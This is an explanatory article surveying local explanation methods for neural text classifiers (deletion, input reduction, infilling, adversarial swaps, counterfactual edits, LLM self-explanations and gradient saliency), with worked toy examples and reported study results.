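# Local explanations of neural text models: perturbation, gradient and surrogate methods, and what randomness does to them

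## What is a local explanation, and what would make it correct?

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one output for one particular input. In natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to process human language, the input is a text and the explanation is usually an attribution, which is a list of numbers showing how much each word or piece of a word contributed to the output. If an email filter sends a message to the spam folder, for example, the attribution might give most of the weight to "winner" and "claim" and almost none to "Dear". Software commonly displays the numbers as a heat map, with the heavier words in darker shades.

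A global explanation covers a model's behaviour on every input. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, gives the classic example of a decision tree, a branching series of questions that a person can follow to see how the tree would treat any case. Neural networks are harder to explain this way because they compute their outputs from up to billions of learned numbers, and a global explanation often requires a special design or large changes to the model. Local methods explain individual predictions and suit models that already exist. Many are post hoc, meaning that they are applied after training and leave the model unchanged. They are in demand in fields such as medicine and justice, where a wrong prediction can hurt someone.

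### From words to a probability

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative reviews. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, work through a small one by hand. Their specimen is a mixed film review that complains of a hokey story and second-rate writing, then praises the cast and the music. The classifier uses six facts about it: three positive words, two negative words, the presence of "no", three first- or second-person pronouns, no exclamation mark, and the logarithm of the review's length, 4.19. It multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results, along with a constant of 0.1:

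2.5×3 − 5.0×2 − 1.2×1 + 0.5×3 + 2.0×0 + 0.7×4.19 + 0.1 = 0.833

This total is the score, or logit. It can take any value, so the classifier converts it to a probability between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Here σ(0.833) = 0.70, a 70 percent probability that the review is positive. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, so the sign of the logit determines the predicted class. The sigmoid is steep near zero and flat at the ends. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 4 to 5 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993. An attribution for the score can therefore look quite different from an attribution for the probability, and a reader needs to know which of the two is being divided up.

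A model like this needs no separate explanation method, because the terms of its sum already show how much each feature contributed: 7.5 from the positive words, −10 from the negative words, 2.9 from the length, and so on.

Neural networks lack this convenience. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a network as a series of such classifiers stacked on top of one another. The network first replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the token's meaning. They give an example of 50 numbers, none of which means anything to a reader by itself. Successive layers then recombine these vectors. Only the last step resembles the sum above, and its features are unnamed ones that the network learned during training.

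Most current language models are transformers, networks that mix information between tokens through attention. For each token, an attention head computes a set of weights over the other tokens, and the network uses these weights to blend their vectors into that token's own. Jurafsky and Martin show a head that links "her" back to "she" in "as she got some expert opinions on the damage to her home". Attention weights have the form of an attribution, with one number per token, but DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, cite several studies in which the weights failed to give faithful explanations. They suspect this is because a token's vector already holds information mixed in from the rest of the text by the time a weight applies to it.

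A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that a function depends on. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that number alone changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the model's error with respect to its weights to improve them. A gradient-based explanation method holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient of the output with respect to the input vectors. For the film-review classifier, the slope of the logit with respect to each feature is that feature's weight, which is the same for every review, whereas in a neural network the slopes vary from text to text.

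Most local explanation methods belong to one of three families. Perturbation methods change the text and record how the output changes. Gradient methods use the slopes of the output with respect to the token vectors. Surrogate methods fit a simple model, usually a linear one, that approximates the network near one text, and report the simple model's weights as the explanation.

### Faithful or merely convincing

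In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that other researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. The film review shows how much the two can differ. Its length contributed 2.9 to the logit, and without that term the total would have been −2.1, so the model would have classified the review as negative. A faithful explanation therefore has to list length among the main reasons, though few readers would find that convincing. A heat-map that highlighted "enjoyable", "great" and "nice" would look more convincing but omit a term on which the outcome depended.

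Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do damage. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge takes the explanation for the model's reasoning, and they think this may be the worst case. Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because the nicer-looking explanations would lead them to trust the model when it is right, even though the highlighted tokens had no bearing on the model's decisions.

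They advise keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because a person who could see whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-provided correct answers, because a method ought to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and using those answers shifts the evaluation towards what the model should have done.

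That leaves the problem of what could count as evidence, given that researchers have no agreed definition of a model's reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg traced the existing tests back to three assumptions, whose validity they leave open:

- **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
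- **The prediction assumption.** On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations of near-identical texts with the same outcome should then be near-identical too, a property that other researchers call stability.
- **The linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. Heat-maps depend on this.

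If researchers apply these criteria strictly, every method fails. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to keep finding such counterexamples. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and measure it for particular tasks or regions of input, so that a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. This seems right, but the difficulty then is how to measure the degree of faithfulness.

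### Two deletion tests

The usual instrument deletes words. If the tokens at the top of an attribution really drove the prediction, then removing them should shake the model's confidence, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung and colleagues turned this into two measures for their benchmark, a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the top tokens according to the explanation. Then, with p always referring to that same class,

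comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a model gives "A warm and funny film" a probability of 0.95 of being positive, and an attribution ranks "warm" and "funny" highest. If removing those words leaves "A and film" with a probability of 0.55, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.40. If keeping only "warm funny" gives 0.93, sufficiency is the drop of 0.02. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, although the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better. Either number can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the top-ranked words raised the predicted probability, which counts against the explanation.

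A single measure is not enough because texts can contain redundant evidence. In "a superb, wonderful film", either adjective alone might keep the predicted probability high. An explanation that selects only "superb" would then score well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because "wonderful" keeps the probability high after "superb" is removed.

An attribution ranks tokens but doesn't set how many count as the top ones, so DeYoung and colleagues repeat each test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and average the results. They also test random rankings as a baseline. For their movie-review model, random rankings produced a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330, and a method that does no better has not found the tokens the model relies on. They separately measure how well the top tokens agree with the passages that people marked, and treat this as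 a measure of plausibility.

Both tests share a weakness. "A and film" is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the model's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, write the deletion into the formulas as an explicit "Replace" function, because a tester can remove a word in several ways, such as cutting it out, replacing it with a special mask token, or setting its vector to zero. In their extreme example, someone trains a network to classify single words by sentiment, then explains its predictions by swapping the word for the mask token. The network never saw the mask token in training, so it could not have learned how to respond to it. Its response depends largely on its initial weights and other training settings, and so does every explanation based on that response.

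Earlier critics had objected that a model's confidence might fall because the altered text is odd, rather than because information was lost. Hase and colleagues do not accept this for a single trained model, where the tester clearly caused the fall by replacing the words. They object instead that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, when on inputs the data never covered, the score partly reflects chance.

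### Where chance comes in

Computers generate random-looking numbers from a starting number called the random seed. The same seed always yields the same sequence, so it fixes every random choice in a run. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2023) treats the seed as the purest example of an arbitrary setting in machine learning. There is no reason to prefer one seed over another in advance, and the only way to learn a seed's effect is to train the model with it.

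Training randomness is variation that arises while the model learns. The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and the effects of dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. Changing the seed would hardly affect the film-review classifier because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the error of a logistic regression model has at most one minimum, and gradient descent can reach it from any starting point. The error of a multi-layer network can have many local minima, and training may get stuck in one of them, so two seeds can produce two different networks, often with no reason to choose one over the other. Models are equally accurate if they are trained alike except for the seed and their test accuracies do not differ significantly. Bogaert and colleagues compare the explanations of such models on texts for which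 the models also make the same prediction, so neither accuracy nor the predictions give a reason to prefer one model.

Explainer randomness comes from the explanation method itself. Some methods use a random sample of altered texts, and a new sample can give different numbers for the same model and text. Fixing the explainer's seed makes the numbers repeatable, but it doesn't affect training randomness or make the numbers correct.

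Generation randomness occurs in models that write text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and a program can draw one at random using those probabilities. In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that" after "So long and thanks for". The drawn token joins the context for the next draw, so one different draw can change the rest of the answer. Researchers developed attribution for a simpler setting, with one input and one output. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out that each generated token is both an output and an input, so a request to explain "the output" could mean several things.

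### A toy model

A useful example is a sentiment classifier whose rules we know completely, applied to the review "The plot is not bad". The classifier adds −1 to the score if "not" is present, −2 if "bad" is present, and a further +4 if both are. No other word affects the score. As before, a positive score means a positive review, and the sigmoid turns the score into a probability.

| Text | Score | Probability of "positive" |
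|---|---|---|
| The plot is not bad | −1 − 2 + 4 = +1 | 0.73 |
| The plot is bad | −2 | 0.12 |
| The plot is not | −1 | 0.27 |
| The plot is | 0 | 0.50 |

The +4 is a feature interaction, an effect that belongs to a combination of features. Jurafsky and Martin use negation as one example of why such interactions are common in language. The interaction breaks the linearity assumption because the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" is present. The toy model is otherwise simple. It involves no training or randomness, and its whole computation can be written in one sentence. The question is which word made it classify "The plot is not bad" as positive.

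## What can be learned by deleting, swapping or rewriting words?

The most direct way to find out what a word contributes is to delete it and run the model again. Researchers call this leave-one-out. Let f(x) be the model's output for the class that it predicts on the full text x, and let x₋ᵢ be the same text without word i. Then

importance of word i = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

The toy model gives "The plot is not bad" a score of +1. Deleting "not" lowers the score to −2, so "not" has an importance of 1 − (−2) = 3. Deleting "bad" lowers it to −1, so "bad" has an importance of 2. The other three words have an importance of 0. Measured in probabilities, the drops are 0.61 for "not" and 0.46 for "bad", so "not" ranks first on both scales.

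These attributions do not add up to the words' joint effect. They sum to five, but deleting both words lowers the score by only one point, from +1 to 0. Leave-one-out counts the +4 interaction twice, because deleting either word removes it, which gives −1 + 4 = 3 for one word and −2 + 4 = 2 for the other. The attributions also don't show that each word on its own lowers the score. Redundant evidence causes the opposite error. Both adjectives in "a superb, wonderful film" can get an attribution near zero, because each makes up for the loss of the other, even though together they decide the outcome.

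Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to three sentiment classifiers. They scored each word by the proportion by which deleting it raised the model's loss, −log P, where P is the probability of the correct label. In their most accurate classifier, "masterpiece" scored 104, meaning that the loss grew to about 105 times its original size. Such scores depend heavily on the original loss, which is close to zero when a model is almost certain of the correct label, so even a small increase can produce a very high score.

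The negative scores are more informative. One positive review in their data reads "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". Deleting "skip" removed 83 percent of the loss, so the classifier had apparently treated the word as a complaint. Because these scores are based on the correct label, they are useful for finding a model's mistakes. An explanation of a prediction should use the predicted label instead, as the formula above does.

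### Deleting until almost nothing is left

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, turned to the words with the lowest scores. If those words really are unimportant, a program should be able to delete them and leave behind the words on which the prediction rests. Their procedure, input reduction, has three steps:

1. Score the importance of every remaining word.
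2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model. If the prediction is the same, return to step 1. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

To save time, they estimated the scores from gradients instead of running the model once per word. Both methods picked the same words for deletion. They also used a beam search, which follows several orders of deletion at once, to find the shortest possible remainder.

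They tested recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, on three tasks. SQuAD has questions about a paragraph, VQA has questions about an image, and SNLI has pairs of sentences in which the second may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. They shortened only the question or the second sentence. On average, about two words remained. One SQuAD paragraph reports that Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money for experiments in Colorado Springs. When they cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

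Feng and colleagues then gave the texts to crowd workers, using 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. The model gave the same answers to the full and reduced texts, but people were less accurate on the reduced ones. The last column of the table shows people's scores after the remedy described below. The figures are percentages, except for SQuAD, where F1 scores give credit for partly correct answers.

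| Task | Full text | Reduced text | Reduced text after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

In a second test, workers compared each remainder with one of the same length made by deleting words at random. They preferred the input-reduction version 54 percent of the time for SQuAD, 62 percent for VQA, and between 42 and 51 percent for the SNLI classes. Feng and colleagues conclude that the remainders look almost random to people, which is fair for SQuAD and SNLI but less so for VQA. People's accuracy also fell unevenly, with hardly any drop on the neutral SNLI pairs.

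Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to lower its confidence on a text that supports no answer. In another example, the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph names the practice grounds of both teams. The word with the lowest importance is "Broncos". Without it, a person couldn't tell which team the question is about, but removing it barely changes the model's answer or confidence. Feng and colleagues regard this as a failure of the model rather than of leave-one-out, which seems right. The model did not need the word, so its low score is accurate, however odd the resulting heat map would look.

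They also found that deleting one word can change another word's importance, which is a bigger problem for heat maps. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one supposedly unimportant word was deleted. An importance score therefore applies only to the text as it stands. In the toy model, "bad" has an importance of +2 while "not" is present. Once "not" is gone, deleting "bad" raises the score from −2 to 0, so its importance is −2.

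Input reduction also exposes a gap in the sufficiency test described earlier, where lower scores are better. The remainder "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, an excellent score. But the model could probably find the answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", in the paragraph with almost no help from the question, so the score is weak evidence that it gave that answer because of the word "did".

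As a remedy, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the models to be unsure about the remainders. The new training objective was to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

where x is an ordinary text with label y, x̃ is a reduced text, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. H is entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over the possible outputs. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed within one percentage point on all three tasks. The average SQuAD remainder grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and "did" became "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts had no such effect. The gains for SNLI were small, though, with remainders growing only from 1.5 words to 2.2. The remedy also replaces the model with a different one, so it is no help to someone who has to explain the model they already have.

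### What to put in the gap

Deleting a word leaves a broken sentence, and a model's response to input unlike its training data can depend partly on the random seed. Replacing the word with a mask token or zero vector can cause the same problem, so some researchers use a language model to fill the gap with plausible words. The best-known version, input marginalization, uses the language model BERT. It runs the classifier on each filled-in text, averages the outputs weighted by the probability BERT assigns to each replacement, and subtracts that average from the original output.

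Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found a flaw in this. The fillings include the original word. If the language model gives that word a probability of q, then on the probability scale

f(x) − average over all fillings = (1 − q) × (f(x) − average over the other fillings)

so the importance of a word shrinks as the word becomes easier to guess. Suppose that a language model, given "The plot is ___ bad", offers "not" with probability 0.9 and "very" with probability 0.1. The toy model gives "The plot is very bad" a probability of 0.12. The importance of "not" is then 0.1 × (0.73 − 0.12) = 0.06, a tenth of its leave-one-out value, although the toy model is exactly the same. In a real sentence about people who "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Whatever a classifier does with that word, infilling will report that it hardly matters.

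Input marginalization uses log-odds instead of probabilities, but it also gives near-zero scores to words that BERT can predict from context. Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers three times, and the scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time. Such words are common, since BERT's first guess was the missing word in roughly half to two thirds of cases across three datasets. The low scores are defensible, because infilling estimates what the model would predict if it did not know the word, and a word the context gives away adds no information. But the scores then largely reflect English and BERT, while the user wanted to know about the classifier.

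Infilling looked better than deletion in earlier work because of how researchers tested it. Pham and colleagues removed the top-ranked words one by one and tracked the classifier's confidence, where a lower average means a better explanation. When the test deleted the words, leave-one-out by deletion scored 0.424 on film reviews and infilling scored 0.473, the worst of four methods. When the test replaced the words using BERT, infilling came first with 0.492 and deletion came last with 0.507. Each method did best on the test that removed words the same way it did. In principle the same bias affects comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so a paper that reports either should state how it removed the words.

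To avoid the bias, they also retrained classifiers on texts without the top-ranked words, expecting accuracy to fall more when the missing words were more important. With 10 percent of the words removed, accuracy fell from 92.6 percent to 74.6 for deletion, 76.2 for infilling and 89.2 for random removal. The difference between deletion and infilling was the only significant one in six comparisons of the two methods. However, retraining shows which words carry information about the label, and the original classifier may have used others.

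More natural text did not help with single words because deleting one lowered accuracy by only one to five percentage points, which left little damage to repair. Stable accuracy does not prove, however, that the seed has no influence on the importance scores. Deleting half the words, as the surrogate method LIME does on average, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points, and in that case infilling brought a small, consistent improvement in the retraining tests. For single words, plain deletion seems a reasonable default.

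### Swapping letters and words

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to make a model fail. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how to find them efficiently in text. Their classifier read news stories letter by letter. HotFlip represents each letter as a vector with a 1 in the slot for that letter and 0 in every other slot. Replacing the letter a with b lowers one slot by 1 and raises another by 1, so the slopes of the loss give an estimate of the damage:

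estimated change in loss = slope for b − slope for a

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. Without the gradient, an attacker would have to run the classifier on each altered text. HotFlip then uses beam search to combine several replacements.

HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday, and the classifier's label went from "World" at 57 percent confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95 percent. When limited to changing 10 percent of the characters, HotFlip could fool the classifier on more than 90 percent of texts, even when the wrong label had to reach 0.9 confidence. The changes barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.5 percent on clean stories and 85.7 percent on altered ones. Training the classifier on such examples reduced the attack's success rate from 98 to 69 percent.

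A successful swap proves that the prediction is fragile at that spot, but not that the model had relied on the original word, "mood". In the toy model, "The plot is bad" scores −2. Replacing "plot" with "not" gives "The not is bad", which scores +1, so a search for damaging swaps would find one at "plot". Yet "plot" contributes nothing to the score, and the change comes entirely from the new word. Something similar probably happens in HotFlip's classifier, which builds each word's vector from its letters. After one changed letter turned "local" into "loral", the nearest words to the new word's vector included "moral" and "coral".

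Swapping a whole word can also change what a text means, in which case a changed prediction exposes no fault. For example, changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" ought to change the prediction. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar vector and the same part of speech, and excluded very common words. Under these rules, they could fool a sentiment classifier with one or two swaps on only 41 texts, 2 percent of those it had classified correctly. One was a negative review that called "enigma" a good name for a film, and changing "good" to "terrific" flipped the label. This example comes closer to an explanation, since it suggests that the classifier gave weight to praise that had no bearing on the reviewer's verdict. In general, though, Li and colleagues seem right that adversarial examples are better for detecting a model's flaws than for interpreting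 its decisions.

### Rewriting until the prediction changes

A counterfactual edit is a small change to a text that makes the model give a different output. Unlike an adversarial swap, it may change the text's meaning. The aim is to learn what in the text would have had to be different for the model to give that other output.

Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose deletion changes the prediction. Checking every set is practical only for short texts, because a text of n words has 2ⁿ sets, over a million for 20 words. So they trained a second network to choose deletions, giving it a larger reward for changing the label with fewer deleted words. On hotel reviews, this network often picked out phrases about the relevant aspect, such as the rooms or the service, but the set it finds may not be the smallest.

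In the toy model, which is small enough to check completely, deleting either "not" or "bad" from "The plot is not bad" changes the prediction to negative. Both edits remove a single word, so they tie as the smallest possible explanation. It is true that the review counted as positive because of "not", and also that it did so because of "bad", but neither statement describes how the two words interact. If a program reports only one edit, the choice is arbitrary and the user can't tell, so it would be better to report both.

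Researchers judge counterfactual edits by three standards. Validity is whether the prediction changes, minimality is how little of the text changes, and fluency is how natural the result reads. An edit can easily meet two of these and fail the third. Replacing a bad review with a rave is valid and fluent, but shows nothing about the original text. A HotFlip edit can be valid and minimal but produce a non-word such as "mooP". Changing one adjective is minimal and fluent, but may not change the prediction.

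*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) adds that an explanation should name the alternative, since people usually ask why one thing happened instead of a particular other thing. In the paper's example, a model reads a letter that mentions meeting Ann at the train station and predicts that she will travel by train. To get the answer "on foot", MiCE edits the passage about the station so that the writer meets Ann at her home on foot. A different edit would explain why the answer was not "by car".

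MiCE first trains a language model as an editor. It hides 20 to 55 percent of the tokens in each training text, choosing those with the largest gradients, and the editor learns to restore them from the label and the remaining text. This teaches the editor which wordings go with which labels. MiCE then hides part of the text under study, puts the desired label in front, and has the editor fill the gaps. It runs the classifier on 15 candidates at a time and repeatedly adjusts the share of hidden tokens, looking for a small share that is enough to change the prediction. If no candidate changes it, MiCE keeps the three best and tries again, for up to three rounds.

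Every edit to a film review changed the prediction, and the average edit affected 17 percent of the words. For newsgroup posts, 99 percent of edits changed the prediction, and the average edit affected 26 percent of the words. For multiple-choice reading questions, 92 percent did, and the average edit affected 33 percent. The edited texts were about as predictable to a language model as the originals, which suggests that they read naturally. The gradients and the labels both helped keep the edits small. On film reviews, hiding random tokens increased the average edit to 26 percent of the words, and withholding the labels increased it to 37 percent.

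Even these "minimal" edits are fairly large. The reviews average about 230 tokens, so 17 percent comes to roughly 40 changes, and the reader still has to work out which of them mattered. The editor's word choices are also partly random, so a second run may return a different edit for the same text and model.

Polyjuice, a system from 2021, writes altered texts as a separate step from testing a model on them. Its developers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on existing collections of counterfactual pairs, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021). The user can request a type of edit, and *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight types, including negation, insertion, deletion and changes of quantifier. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) explains that the user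 can also mark the place for the edit with a blank, but it sometimes found leftover blank markers in the output.

Polyjuice generates its variants without using the classifier, and a filter then keeps those that change the classifier's prediction the most. The survey therefore doubts whether the result reflects the model. This doubt seems overstated, because an edit that flips a prediction is a fact about the model wherever the edit came from. The real risk is that the generator never proposes the most revealing edit. *TIGTEC* (2023) objects on more practical grounds that Polyjuice needs counterfactual pairs to learn from, which many classification tasks lack.

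Newer systems prompt a large language model for the edit, without special training, but the first attempt often fails to change the prediction. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, which runs the classifier on each edit. If the prediction has not changed, the language model revises the edit using feedback, up to a fixed number of rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, the words with the highest attributions, or the language model's own written critique. The loop stops at the first success, which mattered because further revision sometimes undid a valid edit.

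Wang and colleagues report that iFlip improved validity by an average of 78.8 percent over three earlier methods, with a 4.95 percent loss in similarity to the original text. Results varied a lot between tests. With Llama 3.3 70B as the writer and all three kinds of feedback together, every edit to a film review changed the prediction, compared with 92 percent for a single plain request, and the edits also stayed slightly closer to the original. On news stories with four possible topics, validity rose from 42 to 97.5 percent, but similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.46 on a scale where 1 means the same. Changing a sports story into a business story evidently takes a substantial rewrite. When iFlip edited the first sentence of an SNLI pair, it still failed about 40 percent of the time. People in a user study preferred iFlip to two of the earlier methods, but the study is weak evidence because it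 had only three participants and ten examples.

### Asking a model to edit for itself

A large language model can also be both the classifier and the editor. The user asks it for a prediction, asks it to edit the text so that it would have predicted something else, and then submits the edited text for a fresh prediction. This second prediction tests the model's explanation of itself in a way that isn't possible with free-form reasons.

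*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) and *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) both concluded that language models are bad at explaining themselves counterfactually. But *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) found that larger models are much better at it. The three studies tested different things and defined success differently.

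| Study | Models | Inputs | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Seven, with 7 to 70 billion parameters | Six datasets, including sentiment, income and school mathematics | The new prediction is the requested one |
| Mayne and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-4.1 and o3 | Short descriptions of a person or house, with two to four facts | The prediction changes, and the edit is close to the smallest that would change it |
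| Kalyvas and colleagues | Ten, with 1 to 72 billion parameters | Film reviews and sentence pairs | The prediction changes |

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the task. On short film reviews, six of the seven models got the requested prediction at least 84 percent of the time. On school mathematics, no model exceeded 13 percent. In one problem about a box of sweets, the model had to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26. The mathematics task is much harder because only one number counts as success.

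They also found that the earlier conversation can distort the test. When one Mistral model could still see its first answer and the request for an edit, its success on mathematics rose from 0 to 86 percent, presumably because it was repeating the number the user had asked for. A valid test therefore has to submit the edited text in a new conversation.

They write that smaller models tended to do better, which would contradict the 2026 study, but their own figures mostly show the opposite. In the main setting, they compare a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on six datasets. The larger model has the higher success rate in 12 of these 18 comparisons, the smaller in 5, and one is a tie.

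Mayne and colleagues set a stricter test. Their inputs had so few possible values, between 1,600 and 1,936 combinations per dataset, that they could obtain the model's prediction for every one. They therefore knew exactly which change was the smallest that would work, which nobody can know for ordinary prose. They measured how far each successful edit overshot it:

excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest input with the other prediction

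When the request did not mention the size of the change, the models nearly always changed their own predictions, but crudely. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease, where 1 is the whole span of the dataset. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset's range in 46 percent of cases. Such an answer is correct but tells the user almost nothing about the point at which the model's prediction changes.

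When asked for the smallest possible change, the models often made edits that were too small to be valid. Average validity on the income data fell from 97 to 36 percent. o3's edits were valid only about 40 percent of the time, although the valid ones were very close to the smallest possible. No model found the exact smallest edit in more than 32 percent of cases on any dataset.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failed edits. Unstable predictions did not explain them. When the income question was reworded in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91 percent of the failed edits failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic did not explain them either, at least for the reasoning models, which could pick the nearest of four inputs almost perfectly. In 30 samples of one DeepSeek model's written reasoning, they found no attempt to predict its own response to a candidate edit, and the model wrote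 as if another system would make the prediction. Explicitly instructing it to predict its own behaviour raised validity only from 21 to 23 percent.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models for minimal changes, but in ordinary text. The success rate on film reviews, averaged over three ways of asking, rose from 4 percent for the smallest Llama model to 89 percent for the largest, and from 12 to 87 percent for the Qwen models. Across all conditions, success rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Most of the gain came at the smaller sizes. With the plainest request, the Llama models succeeded on 3, 44, 80 and 82 percent of reviews at 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

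These results are compatible. Mayne and colleagues also found that large models can change their own predictions, and every model whose size they give has at least 27 billion parameters, beyond the range where scale helped most in the 2026 study. The disagreement is over whether changing the prediction is enough. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, a model turns a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unable to engage its audience into one that calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Almost any competent classifier would change its answer, so the edit is better evidence that the model understands film reviews than that it can predict its own behaviour. The edit also does not show which of the three complaints mattered. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edits stayed to the original, but they do not claim that smaller edits would have failed. Testing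 each edit on other models would help to show whether a model is predicting its own behaviour or only using its knowledge of the task.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to list the decisive words before editing them. The edits then usually stayed closer to the original and were more plausible, overlapping more with the passages that people had marked as evidence. But they were not always more faithful, since their success rate on film reviews rose for every Llama model and fell for the three largest Qwen models.

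All three studies ran their main tests without random draws, except on o3, which doesn't allow this. A changed prediction could therefore be attributed to the edit. For longer generated answers, researchers would first have to hold the draws fixed. The newest model tested in these studies dates from 2025, so it is unknown how current models would do on the stricter test.

Self-explanations may be useful even if they are not faithful. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people and other language models a yes-or-no question with a model's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version of the question. Both groups predicted better after reading the model's explanation. The weaker language model gained about 30 percentage points. The stronger one gained about 15, because it could already predict many of the answers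 without an explanation.

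## What do gradients say about which words mattered?

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model for every word. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text, and gives the slope of the output with respect to every word vector. Researchers call an attribution made from these slopes a saliency map. The name comes from image classification, where the result is a picture.

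A slope measures sensitivity. A word is either in a text or not, but the network receives it as a vector, and a vector can move by any amount. Let e be a word's vector, g the gradient of the output f with respect to it, and δ a small shift of the vector. If the other words stay as they are,

f(e + δ) ≈ f(e) + g · δ

where the dot product g · δ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. HotFlip used the same approximation to choose its letter swaps.

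### One number per word

A word's gradient has as many entries as its vector, often hundreds, but a heat map shows one number per word. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares the usual ways to reduce the gradient to one number. The table applies them to an example word with the vector (1, 2) and the gradient (3, −4).

| Method | Calculation | Result |
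|---|---|---|
| Mean | (3 − 4) / 2 | −0.5 |
| L1 norm | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| L2 norm | √(9 + 16) | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 3×1 − 4×2 | −5 |

The two norms measure only how steep the slope is. They are never negative, so they can't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. In an example from Lopardo and colleagues, every method gave the word "questionable" in a review a high weight, but among the gradient methods only gradient times input marked it as negative. The mean can be negative, but it measures the slope as all the entries rise together, a direction with no particular meaning.

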